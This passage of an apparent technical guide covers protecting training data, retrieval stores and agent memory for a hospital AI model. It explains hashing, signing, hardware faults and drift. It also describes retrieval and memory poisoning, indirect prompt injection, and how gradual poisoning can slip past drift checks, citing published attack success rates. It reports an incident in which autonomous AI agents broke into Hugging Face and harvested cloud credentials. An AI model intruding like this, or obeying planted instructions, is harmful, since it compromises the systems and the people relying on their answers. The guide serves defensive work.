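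The properties of the image files also revealed the label, because scans with and without tumours came from different sources. A simple program using only file properties such as size and dimensions distinguished the two groups with 95.9% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each group. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises tumours. The image models did not receive those properties as input, however, so the result doesn't prove that they used differences between the sources to classify the scans.

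Splitting records at random causes the same problem in the pharmacy log. If 20% of records go into the test set and a patient has ten, the chance that all ten land on the same side is

0.8¹⁰ + 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 11%

About 89% of such patients would therefore appear in both sets. The hospital group should split the data by patient instead of by record before it fills in missing values or chooses variables. To show that the model works at a new hospital, the group also has to keep at least one hospital out of training. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that tissue-scan benchmarks overlapped with training data more by institution than by case, even where removing shared cases seemed to have worked. Using a public test set may not solve the problem, since *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) found all 753 rows of one such set in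 a training collection.

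## Storing data and recording its history

Once the hospital group has split its data, the files should stop changing, so a hash that no longer matches is a warning.

### From arrival to training

The group can protect its stored data in six steps:

1. Hash every file on arrival and write a manifest, which lists the files with their hashes.
2. Sign the manifest.
3. Keep the manifest and the signing key on a different system from the data.
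4. Let only a few people and programs write to the data, and let the training program only read them.
5. Record every change in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones.
6. When training starts, check the signature, recompute the hashes and stop if anything differs.

An intruder who can edit both the data and the manifest can change a recorded dose, compute the file's new hash and enter it in the manifest. The manifest's signature exposes this only if the intruder can't use the signing key.

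The NSA recommends storing each lasting change as a new entry, even if someone only cropped a picture. If the check fails at the start of a training run, the agency advises aborting the run and auditing the whole database.

Each log entry can include the hash of the entry before it, so that editing an old entry makes the later hashes wrong. An administrator could still rewrite the log from that point on. To detect this, someone outside the team should regularly save a copy of the latest hash.

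A manifest protects only the files it lists. Similarly, developers often sign a model's weights but not the templates and settings around them, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits the unsigned files. Signing the whole bundle and checking it at run time would prevent that attack. The hospital group's manifest should likewise include labels, contractors' instructions, scripts and the list of patients in the test set. The manifest check should also reject unlisted files, or an attacker could add a file of false entries without changing the existing ones.

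### Proving one file among a million

Suppose the dataset has 1,048,576 files. At 32 bytes per hash, the list of hashes takes up about 34 megabytes. Someone who wants to check a single photograph shouldn't need the whole list.

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the hashes in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash remains, called the root. For four files with hashes a, b, c and d, the root is

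root = H( H(a, b), H(c, d) )

where H is the hash function. To prove that the third file belongs to the dataset, the group supplies d and H(a, b). The recipient hashes the file to get c, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a, b), and compares the answer with the signed root.

Each doubling of the number of files adds one hash to the proof. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, the proof for one file needs 20 hashes:

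20 × 32 = 640 bytes

The proof shows that this file is in the signed dataset but doesn't show that the other files are still intact. To check the entire dataset, the group has to read every file again and rebuild the tree. If the new root differs, the group can follow the mismatched hashes down 20 levels to find a changed file.

### Changes between the check and the use

Someone can change training files after an engineer checks them and before training starts. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes the same gap for KServe, a platform that runs trained models. In the paper's proposed design, the platform checks a model once, after downloading it to a folder that other programs may share. One of those programs could then alter the model, and if the model server restarts on its own, it loads the stored copy without another check.

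Speed is a common reason to skip checks, but the time they add depends on how the program does them. In Kliukovkin's measurements, hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate check afterwards added up to 53%. On a 40-minute download, that would be about 2 seconds versus up to 21 minutes. Kliukovkin contributes to KServe and was testing his own proposal, but he published his test program and measurements so that others can repeat them.

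Training data are exposed for longer, since a run may last weeks and read each file several times. The hospital group could copy the dataset to storage that nobody can write to during the run, then check the copy. Or the training program could hash each file when loading it and train on the same bytes. Hashing files separately and then reopening them leaves time, however short, for them to change.

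### What a valid signature leaves open

Checking a file against its hash can detect changes made after the hash was computed, but not whether the file was already poisoned. A signature also identifies whoever held the key, but that person may be dishonest or mistaken.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) shows how this affects downloaded models. Many users run a quantized copy, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory. Someone other than the original developer usually makes this copy and could sign a backdoored version as validly as a faithful one. To check that the copy is faithful, a user has to repeat the conversion from the original and compare the hashes.

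Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized files on Hugging Face. None supplied everything that their test required, because none recorded the build environment, which includes the compiler and its settings. This is partly because the file format has no field for that information. In a trial with four collections, the published details were not enough to reproduce any file in the most common 4-bit format. After supplying missing settings, the researchers reproduced seven of eight quantized files exactly on one type of processor. Ordinary software is much more reproducible. More than 96% of packages in Debian, a version of Linux, passed tests that required an independent rebuild to match exactly.

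The hospital group can use the same method on processed data by rerunning its import script on the signed original logs and comparing the result with the stored training file. This would reveal an edit made after processing, if the script always gives the same output for the same input. It would not reveal a false entry in the original logs, because the entry would appear in both files.

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains how Sigstore, a widely known system for signing files, avoids long-lived keys. A publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file. A public log records the signature, which shows who signed the file but not which download site supplied it. *Sentry* (2025) adapts Sigstore's format to datasets as well as models.

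Adoption of signing is uneven. According to Kliukovkin, the chipmaker Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue, but enforcing those signatures when a platform downloads a model still takes manual work. Batzolis and colleagues say that many models reach users without any integrity check because no signing standard is widely adopted. Even if every dataset and model were signed, people would still need a way to link them, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that current methods can't efficiently prove that a model came from a particular signed dataset.

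### Outsiders with permission to write

In June 2023 the security company Wiz warned Microsoft about a storage link that one of its employees had published on GitHub while contributing to open-source AI models. The link contained an access token, a string that works like a password. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the token let anyone delete or overwrite files as well as read them. The GitHub page had instructions for downloading a model from the same storage account.

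Microsoft blocked outside access two days after the warning (Microsoft, 2023). Its own scanner had found the link, but the company had mistaken the result for a false alarm. Microsoft now recommends tokens that cover as few files as possible and expire within an hour. Its account lists the private information that the token exposed but does not address whether anyone had altered a model.

Later that year, the security company Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for leaked Hugging Face tokens. SecurityWeek reports that Lasso found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, and that 655 of the tokens had write permission. The Decoder's *Lasso Security investigation uncovers major HuggingFace API token exposure* adds that Lasso could write to 14 datasets and so could have poisoned them. Lasso did not show that anyone had done this.

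Hugging Face tightened control of its access tokens after intruders got into Spaces, its service for hosting small applications. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that the company removed tokens shared by whole organisations, which made it easier to trace who had done what. The company also planned to replace general read and write tokens with ones that give narrower permissions.

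Narrower tokens do not help if an intruder can steal credentials from inside the company. When the hostile dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines in July 2026, intruders used that access to collect cloud credentials and move into several internal clusters. Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, and OpenAI later concluded that the agents were probably its own. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and found no evidence of changes to public models or datasets.

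That is better evidence than the 2023 reports provide, because investigators looked for changes, but it depends on which machines and records they examined. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no unauthorised package does not prove that the intruders lacked permission to write one.

The following table separates permission to change data from evidence that someone changed them.

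| Finding | What it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A leaked token allows writing | An outsider could have changed the files | Nobody used the token |
| The access log shows an unexpected write | Someone wrote to a file | The new content is the same as the old |
| A file no longer matches a trustworthy hash | The content changed | The cause was an accident |
| Every file matches its trustworthy hash | The content is the same as when the group hashed it | Someone changed a file and restored it after a training run had read it |

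The group should keep both the manifest and the hashes that the training program computed during the run, because a later check can miss a brief change.

### Hardware errors

Stored values can also change without anyone editing them. Computers store numbers as bits, each 0 or 1, and radiation or faulty hardware can flip a bit. The harm depends on which bit flips. If a model parameter of 0.5 is stored in the usual 32-bit format, flipping the least important bit changes it by about 0.00000006. Flipping the most important bit of the exponent, the part that sets the number's scale, changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

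Error-correcting memory stores check bits alongside the data. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, which lets the hardware correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three or more flips may go unnoticed or cause a wrong correction. This memory also can't detect a wrong calculation, because it stores whatever value the processor sends.

Attackers can flip bits deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses rows of memory so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. Researchers have shown that this can work on GPUs, which most AI training uses. An attacker who shares a GPU with the hospital group might therefore damage the group's model without having permission to write to it. Error-correcting memory makes this harder, and not sharing the GPU prevents other users from attacking this way.

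Silent data corruption is a hardware error that alters stored or computed values without raising an alarm. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two figures for how often it occurs in very large training runs. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every nine days. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

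Meta was using about 16,000 GPUs, so its count works out to one interruption per

16,000 × 54 × 24 / 6 ≈ 3.5 million GPU-hours

At that rate, a team with eight GPUs would see one in about 49 years. The true rate is probably higher, since the count excludes errors that never interrupted training. The average is also misleading for a small team, because a few defective machines cause many of the errors. A team that rents one of those machines may see errors every day.

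Ma and colleagues studied how such machines affect a model, using 15 that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran identical training on both. They had first confirmed that healthy machines gave exactly the same results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

Most of the errors were small. The gradient determines how training adjusts the parameters, and its error in a single training step was at most 5.1% of its correct size. During pretraining, the training loss (the model's error, which engineers monitor) was nearly identical on healthy and faulty machines, although the parameters slowly drifted apart. One machine made no errors for about 450 steps and then started to diverge, so a short test would have missed the fault.

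Fine-tuning usually turned out well too. The predictions of the faulty machines' models differed from those of the healthy machine's model no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one reading-comprehension task, the loss on one faulty machine jumped near the end of training, and the finished model got every test question wrong, while the healthy machine's model got 90.8% right. Other machines had similar jumps earlier in training and recovered.

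In these experiments, each faulty machine trained a model by itself. In a run on thousands of machines, one faulty machine would contribute only a small part of each adjustment to the model, so its effect might be weaker. A full pretraining run also lasts much longer than these tests did, which gives a rare failure more time to occur.

Later experiments also showed that the size of an error is a poor predictor of its harm. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that some large errors fade as training continues while others bias later adjustments and do lasting damage. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studied permanent GPU faults and also found that the loss can look normal while the parameters are wrong.

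Repeating a calculation is the most dependable check, but repeating every step would double the work. Ma and colleagues tried arithmetic checksums, which take less computation but didn't detect the errors reliably. They suggest keeping one spare machine that repeats a different machine's work at each step. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, instead look for suspicious adjustments and recompute only the steps that produced them. This method worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. It is less likely to catch the slow drift that Ma and colleagues saw, because no single step looks wrong.

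The hospital group can adopt the cloud provider's test, which runs a small training job and compares the output with a known correct result. Running it before and after fine-tuning would catch many faulty machines. File hashes would catch a bit that flipped on a disk, but not an error that occurred in memory before the group first hashed the file.

### Records of where data came from

Several kinds of record describe a dataset's history. A datasheet describes the dataset's contents, collection method and purpose. A lineage log records each processing step. Content credentials are signed notes about the origin and edits of a picture or other media file, attached to the file itself. A bill of materials lists a product's components, which for an AI system can include its datasets. The EU AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for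 training.

| Record | What it establishes | Who can forge it or leave things out | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | What its author claims about the data | The author | Voluntary, with many gaps in published datasets |
| Lineage log | Which steps the pipeline recorded | Anyone who controls the pipeline and the log | Mostly inside organisations |
| Content credentials | Who signed the file and which edits they declared | The signer can lie; others can remove the credentials | The NSA recommends them for tracking media |
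| Bill of materials | Which components the supplier listed | The supplier, or an attacker if nobody signed it | Common for software, newer for AI |
| EU summary | What the provider says it trained on, in general terms | The provider | A legal duty for new general-purpose models since August 2025 |

The NSA warns that content credentials give viewers context for judging whether a picture is truthful but can't establish whether it is. The EU summary doesn't include a hash for every document, so outsiders can't use it to find out whether a particular poisoned page was in the training data.

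Very detailed records can also help attackers, so the hospital group could publish its main sources and Merkle root and give the full log only to auditors.

### How reliable published documentation is

Most audits measure what is missing from documentation, which is easier to count than what is wrong. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) started with about 152,000 models on Hugging Face that either had at least one "like" or were models from which those were derived. They could link only about 40,000 (26%) to an identifiable training dataset. They could not match 19% of the 12,514 different dataset names in the models' documentation to a dataset on the site.

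They also checked 1,015 datasets with permissive licence labels, which indicate that users may reuse the data freely under certain conditions. Only 3.5% included the full licence text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the models trained on datasets with both, only 28% kept the notice. Without a licence file, users have less evidence of permission, though the label may still be correct. The sample covered only datasets used to train a model that was then used in a working application, so obscure datasets may have even poorer records.

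Medical data have similar gaps. *VIDS* (2026) scored four well-known collections of medical images on how well they documented provenance, and the average was 0.4 out of 5. Three of the four didn't record who had made each label, when, or with what tool. *VIDS* proposes a new documentation standard and used its own criteria, so older datasets were bound to score badly. But without these details, the hospital group couldn't trace a cluster of wrong labels to one person.

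Actual errors in documentation take longer to find because someone has to compare it with the data. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) compared descriptions of datasets with the original papers, the dataset pages and, where possible, the files. One release contained far fewer items in the language under study than its paper described, because its creators had never uploaded some parts. Other people's descriptions implied that native speakers had written two datasets that the creators had machine-translated from English. These examples show what to look for, but not how common such errors are in datasets generally.

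The group can test a datasheet before relying on it by counting the files, comparing their languages and dates with those in the description, and asking the supplier where a random sample of records came from. A supplier who can't answer for 20 sampled records probably doesn't have reliable provenance for the rest.

### Versions and backups

Each version of the dataset should have its own signed manifest, and each training run should record which version it used. The group doesn't need a full copy each time. If 1% of the files change every month, twelve full copies take twelve times the original space, while storing only the changed files takes

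1 + 11 × 0.01 = 1.11 times

This saving carries a risk because several versions now depend on the same stored file. If that file is corrupted, all of those versions are damaged, so the group also needs separate backups.

Backups can preserve the corruption as well. Suppose the group backs up its data every night and keeps each copy for 30 days. If a bad script changes some doses on 1 March and nobody notices until 15 April, every remaining backup contains the wrong doses. Keeping one copy from each month for two years would leave an older version to restore. At least one copy should be out of reach of the accounts that can change the live data, because an intruder with those accounts could otherwise overwrite both the live data and the backups. The group should also restore a backup occasionally and check it against the manifest, since an untested backup may not work.

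The group should keep a model's training data at least as long as it uses the model, unless the law requires earlier deletion. If it deletes the data sooner, it may have no clean data for retraining. But keeping data indefinitely increases the risk of theft, because someone could steal any old copy of a pharmacy log.

### Deleting data from a permanent record

Deleting a file often removes only the computer's reference to it, and the contents stay on the drive until something overwrites them. The NSA recommends that organisations overwrite a drive, erase its memory blocks or use cryptographic erasure before reusing or discarding it. Cryptographic erasure means storing the data encrypted and later destroying the key, which makes the data unreadable. If each patient's records have their own key, destroying that key also makes the backup copies unreadable, unless someone has kept a copy of the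 key.

An append-only log makes deletion harder. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances, but nobody can remove a patient's name from a log that can't be edited. The NSA advises using append-only databases "where feasible", while accepting that organisations may need to delete older material.

The usual solution is to keep personal data out of the log and record only its hash. The group can then delete the patient's file and leave the hash in place. In a Merkle tree, the root stays the same and the proofs for all other files still work.

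A plain hash may still identify the patient. If the group hashed a five-digit patient number, anyone could hash all 100,000 possible numbers in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. Adding a long random value to each record before hashing prevents this if the group stores the value outside the log and deletes it with the record. Before it designs the log, the group should settle the legal question of whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data.

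After a deletion, the group should log when it happened, who approved it and which versions it affected. The group can no longer rebuild those versions exactly, so it can't fully repeat old training runs that used them. It may also have to keep the patient's medical record for legal reasons while removing the same information from its training data.

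## Documents and memory that the model reads at run time

Hashes and write permissions protect the hospital group's guidelines in storage, but the model still has to find the right guideline and use it correctly. Looking up documents before answering, known as retrieval-augmented generation, takes four steps:

1. In advance, a program splits each document into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
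2. When a doctor asks a question, the program computes its embedding too and picks the most similar passages, often five or ten.
3. The program copies those passages into the prompt, the text that the model receives, next to the question.
4. The model writes an answer based on the prompt.

The score for a question Q and a passage T is

score(Q, T) = sim( f(Q), g(T) )

where f and g compute the embeddings and sim measures how close they are. The score doesn't depend on who wrote the passage.

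Many assistants also have a saved memory, which holds facts about a user or notes from earlier tasks. Either the model saves entries itself, or a separate program selects them from the conversation. In later sessions, the system adds relevant entries to the prompt. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that memory systems also rank entries by similarity without checking whether they can be trusted, so a convincing planted entry can rank as high as a genuine one.

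### Five passages among a million

An attacker who poisons training data has to plant enough documents to change the model's parameters, then wait for the next training run. A passage planted in a retrieval store works as soon as the program indexes it and retrieves it for a single question. Deleting the passage stops it from affecting new answers, but doesn't undo decisions that users, such as doctors, have already based on earlier ones.

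Suppose the group's store holds a million passages, and an attacker plants five that give a wrong starting dose for one drug. The five make up 0.0005% of the store, but if the search returns five passages and the planted ones rank highest, they are all the model reads about that dose. Adding nine million passages on other subjects would cut their share of the store to a tenth without changing the answer. If the original million instead included 50,000 bad passages on a subject nobody asks about, they would make up 5% of the store and do no harm.

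Random checks work poorly for the same reason. Someone who read 10,000 passages at random would have about a 5% chance of finding any of the five planted passages. The group would do better to search for the starting dose of each of its 500 riskiest drugs and read the top five results for each, or 2,500 passages in total. This would miss planted passages that rank highly only for differently worded questions.

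### Being retrieved and being believed

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) identified two conditions a planted passage must meet to work. It must be similar enough to the question for the search to return it, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer once in the prompt. They built each passage from a copy of the target question and about 30 words supporting a false answer.

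In one test, researchers planted five passages for each of 100 factual questions in each of three stores, which held 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. Each passage combined the question with false statements supporting the attacker's answer. Google's PaLM 2, answering from the top five search results, gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. When the passages contained only the question, the search nearly always returned them, but the attack succeeded for only 2–6% of questions. When they contained only the false statements, it succeeded for 57–100%, because some of the statements were already similar enough to the question for the search to return them.

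The test favoured the attacker because the search returned exactly as many passages as the researchers had planted. When it returned more, genuine passages filled the remaining places and the success rate fell. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among the results. But *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reports that some later attacks need only one passage. One presents the false answer as a correction confirmed by the latest data, which may lead a model to ignore several older passages.

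An attacker can get planted documents retrieved without knowing the exact question. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, using two scientific collections of 5,183 and 3,633 documents. For each of 162 long queries, they planted five documents that each contained only two of the query's significant words, chosen at random. At least one planted document reached the top ten results for 39.5% of these queries, rising to 89.5% when the documents contained four of the words.

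When the planted documents contained the full query, ranking quality fell by 40–62% in the older search methods that Sung and colleagues tested. With one of those methods, though, more than half of the queries still had a relevant document in the top ten. They didn't measure the answers, so it is unclear how often a model would have used the genuine document. Their collections are also small, and a larger store may contain more genuine passages that compete with the planted ones.

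Many deployed systems use a second model, called a reranker, to reorder the search results. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that many published attacks become much weaker when a system splits documents into small pieces and reranks the pieces. Splitting can separate the part that matches the question from the part that gives the false answer. But the passages in the original PoisonedRAG attack were so short that a system using pieces of a few hundred words would usually keep them whole.

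### When a model reads data as instructions

A planted document can also contain instructions for the model. The prompt is a single sequence of tokens that combines the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved text. Developers can mark where each part begins, and models are trained to follow these marks, but this doesn't guarantee that a model will treat retrieved text only as information. If a supplier's leaflet contains an instruction addressed to AI assistants, the model may follow it as though the doctor had written it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

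Anyone who can add text to the store may therefore be able to influence anything the model is allowed to do. If the model can only answer questions, the worst result is a bad answer. If it can also send messages or edit patient records, an outsider who can write to the store may be able to use those powers indirectly. The hospital group should keep suppliers' leaflets in a separate store and let only pharmacists add guidelines. When the model reads a leaflet, the system should prevent it from editing records or saving memories.

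Ordinary users may also be able to write to an agent's memory. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) cites an attack called MINJA, which planted records in an agent's memory using only queries and succeeded 76.8% of the time. If the hospital group's assistant saves notes from every conversation in a memory that all staff share, anyone who can ask it a question can write to that memory.

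### Poisoned memory in current systems

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested whether a document could make an assistant save a false memory about its user. They hid instructions in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents, and tested six models on 700 such cases. When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of false memories about preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. For false memories meant to change how the assistant used tools, the figures were 91.5% and 6.5%.

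The researchers then started new sessions without the original document. When the user asked about a related subject, the system retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time. The full attack, from saving the memory to using it, succeeded in 41–74% of related conversations and 3–66% of related tasks with tools, depending on the model. It succeeded at most 5% of the time when the request was unrelated.

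Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and each assistant saved the false memory in 24 cases. They chose attacks that had already worked in their tests, so the result confirms that the problem exists in real products but doesn't mean that 96% of new attacks would succeed. *MemForm* (2026), another test of memory poisoning, similarly cautions that its success rates don't measure how common attacks are in deployed systems.

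Tests that start with an empty memory store may exaggerate the danger of a malicious memory, because a new memory has little competition there. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. In one experiment, they filled each memory with about 48 harmless conversations. They then added a malicious instruction to a single tool result, such as an email that the agent read, and had the agent continue with other tasks.

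| Memory system | Instruction saved | Retrieved in later tasks | Carried out in later tasks | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

The attack was weaker in all five systems than in the same test without the earlier conversations. When Letta's memory started empty, the agent carried out the instruction in about 15% of later tasks. Even a low rate per task can affect many runs. With Memora, the agent followed the instruction in about 5% of later tasks, but nearly half of the runs included at least one task in which it did so.

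Deleting the planted entry may not be enough, because when an agent follows a planted instruction, the system may save a record of the action that repeats the instruction. In an A-MEM test that started with an empty memory, 63% of the retrievals that returned poisoned text included an entry created or altered after the original attack. In 13%, the original entry did not appear. The hospital group therefore needs to record which earlier memories and documents were in the prompt when the system saved each new entry, so that it can find the copies.

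### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Main cost | Measured effect | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write permissions | Staff time to approve changes | Not measured in these experiments | A dishonest insider, or outside text in an approved document |
| Source labels with a warning | A little extra text in each prompt | GPT-5.5 saved 4.6% of false memories instead of 99.8%, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still saved 78.8% (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Instructions that a model follows despite the label; false facts |
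| Agreement among passages | 7.3 seconds per question | Wrongly rejected 42% of clean documents (Kumar and Sahaym) | Planted passages that outnumber genuine ones |
| Expiry and review of memories | Loss of correct old entries; staff time | Not measured separately | Anything that takes effect before the expiry date or review |

Restricting who can write to the store should come first because it prevents most outsiders from planting anything there. It doesn't help if the store must include outside material, such as suppliers' leaflets or incoming email.

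Source labels are easy to add, but how well they work depends on the model. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, wrapping outside text in markers and warning the model not to save memories from it reduced the attack success rate to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 69.6% of attacks still worked on GPT-5.4. Another defence used tuned instructions without labels and cut the rate for Kimi K2.6 to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% after the researchers adapted the attack. The hospital group would have to repeat such tests whenever it changed models.

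A label can also limit how much weight the system gives a passage. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* found that attackers can fool a system that judges trust by content alone, because a confident tone earns a high score. It recommends

trust = min( trust in the source, trust in the content )

so that an email from an unknown sender gets a low score however authoritative it sounds. This is close to Biba's low-water mark policy, and it likewise can't detect a mistake in a trusted source.

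As with web pages, agreement between passages means little if they share a source, so five passages from one supplier should count as one. The method in the table looks for contradictions among the retrieved passages and keeps a consistent group. Kumar and Sahaym measured its speed on an ordinary processor, and it would probably run faster on a graphics processor. The method also rejected 42% of clean documents, which is a more serious problem than its speed because a doctor might never see the warning that matters.

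Cheaper filters check each retrieved passage for signs of poisoning, but published tests may overstate how well they work. Kumar and Sahaym note that PoisonedRAG's code copies the whole target question into every passage, which is easy to detect. When they deleted the question from the original passages, the search still returned 93% of them, but a filter called RAGuard missed 76.3% instead of 19.1%. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, 12 gave no false-positive rate for the setting in use. Before buying such a filter, the group should ask for its miss rate on poisoned passages without the copied question and the share of clean documents it rejects.

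Expiry limits how long a false memory can do harm. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a system that gives each entry a trust score and lowers it with age. If the score halved every 30 days, an entry that started at 0.8 would be at 0.1 after 90 days. But a newly planted entry would start with its full score, while the score of a correct note about a patient's allergy would fall. Expiry therefore suits temporary preferences better than medical facts. The group should set a date by which a pharmacist must confirm or replace each guideline.

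Reviewing every memory takes a lot of work. If 1,000 clinicians each generated five memories a day, checking them at ten seconds each would take about 14 hours a day. The group could instead require approval only for memories that might affect a dose, a recipient or the use of a tool.

### Measuring drift

A deployed model's input also changes without anyone tampering with it, as new drugs arrive, patients get older and hospitals merge. This drift is systematic change over time, such as a steady rise in the usual dose of a drug. Gopinath and colleagues distinguish it from a single input unlike anything in the training data, such as one patient on a very unusual dose.

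A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides the values into bands and compares each band's share in the training data, eᵢ, with its current share, aᵢ:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

It is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. In this invented example, doses of one drug have risen since training:

| Dose | Training share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
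|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 mg | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| 5 to under 10 mg | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| 10 to under 20 mg | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| 20 mg or more | 5% | 15% | 0.110 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.156 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher means large change. The highest doses account for most of the total here, so a pharmacist should look at those first.

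The usual PSI thresholds don't account for sample size. With B bands and n current records, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly (B − 1)/n if the training set is large. For a drug that the pharmacies dispense only 30 times a month, four bands would give an average PSI of about 0.1 even if nothing had changed.

PSI also doesn't detect a change in the correct answer. If regulators halve the safe dose of a drug, doctors may keep asking the same questions while the model's answers become dangerous. The NSA lists changes in how inputs relate to outputs as one cause of drift and recommends monitoring a model's performance as well as its inputs.

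### Telling drift from an attack

Attacks can be gradual and drift can be abrupt, so the NSA's rule that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack can fail both ways. Suppose an attacker adds false entries to the pharmacy log so that the share of doses of 20 mg or more rises by one percentage point a month, from 5% to 15%. The group calculates the PSI using two bands, below 20 mg and 20 mg or more. If it compares each month with the one before, the PSI never exceeds 0.002. If it compares each month with the original training data, the PSI passes 0.1 in the ninth month and reaches 0.12 in the tenth.

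Regular retraining, which the NSA recommends to counter drift, can hide this attack. If the group retrains every three months and uses the latest data as its new baseline, the PSI never gets above about 0.015, and each new model is trained on more false entries than the last. The group should also keep comparing new data with an old, verified baseline.

An accident can also look like an attack. Suppose 90% of patients weigh under 100 kg, and the ward's scales switch to pounds overnight. If only 3% of patients weigh under 100 pounds, the PSI for two bands, readings under 100 and readings of 100 or more, jumps to about 4.9.

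To find the cause of a change, the group can calculate the PSI separately for each hospital, device and user account. If the change started in one ward on the day its scales received an update, the update is the likely cause. If high doses are becoming more common only in one account's entries, the group should check those entries against patients' charts, because the account may belong to a specialist who has started treating sicker patients.

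Drift monitoring would probably miss the five planted passages. They don't change the questions doctors ask, and if only one question in 10,000 concerns that drug, they barely change the overall pattern of answers.

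## Test sets, proxies and the conclusions people draw

The hospital group could protect its data at every earlier stage and still approve an unsafe model, because managers usually judge a model by its test score. That score is misleading if the answer key contains errors or if the model was trained on the questions. Even an accurate score can lead to a false conclusion if people misunderstand what it measures.

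A test set is also small, so an attacker needs to change very little. Suppose the group's test has 1,000 questions, and five are about a drug whose dose an attacker has falsified in the training data. A poisoned model would get those five wrong, and a pharmacist might notice the pattern. If the attacker also changes the five reference answers to the false dose, the poisoned model gets full marks on them and a clean model loses half a percentage point.

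### Wrong reference answers

Accidental errors in a test can also make a worse model look better. Suppose a share e of the reference answers is wrong. If a model answers a share a of the other questions correctly and reproduces a share m of the wrong answers, its score is

(1 − e)a + em

With 6% of the reference answers wrong, a perfect model scores 94%. A model that has memorised all the wrong answers and gets 95% of the other questions right scores

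0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 1 ≈ 95.3%

It appears to beat the perfect model, although only 89.3% of its answers are really correct.

The 6% is close to a real figure. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged labels that disagreed with a model's predictions, and five online workers reviewed each flagged example that was checked. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. On average, at least 3.3% of a test set's labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of sketches.

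In ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, they confirmed errors in 5.8% of the 50,000 validation images. But the program had flagged only about 11% of the images. Experts who examined a sample of the rest found problems with 16% of the labels, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. More than half of those extra problems were photographs that fitted two labels, such as a picture of two objects, so the higher estimate depends on counting these as errors.

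Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 image models on the full test set. But on the images whose labels had a clear correction, the top model, NASNet, fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Some reversal was inevitable, since a model that gives an image its original, wrong label can't also give it the right one. Still, the larger models seem to have learned the labellers' habitual mistakes, which raises their scores on a test with the same mistakes.

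### What recent audits counted

Audits often report a single percentage, which may refer to the whole test or only to the part that the auditors examined.

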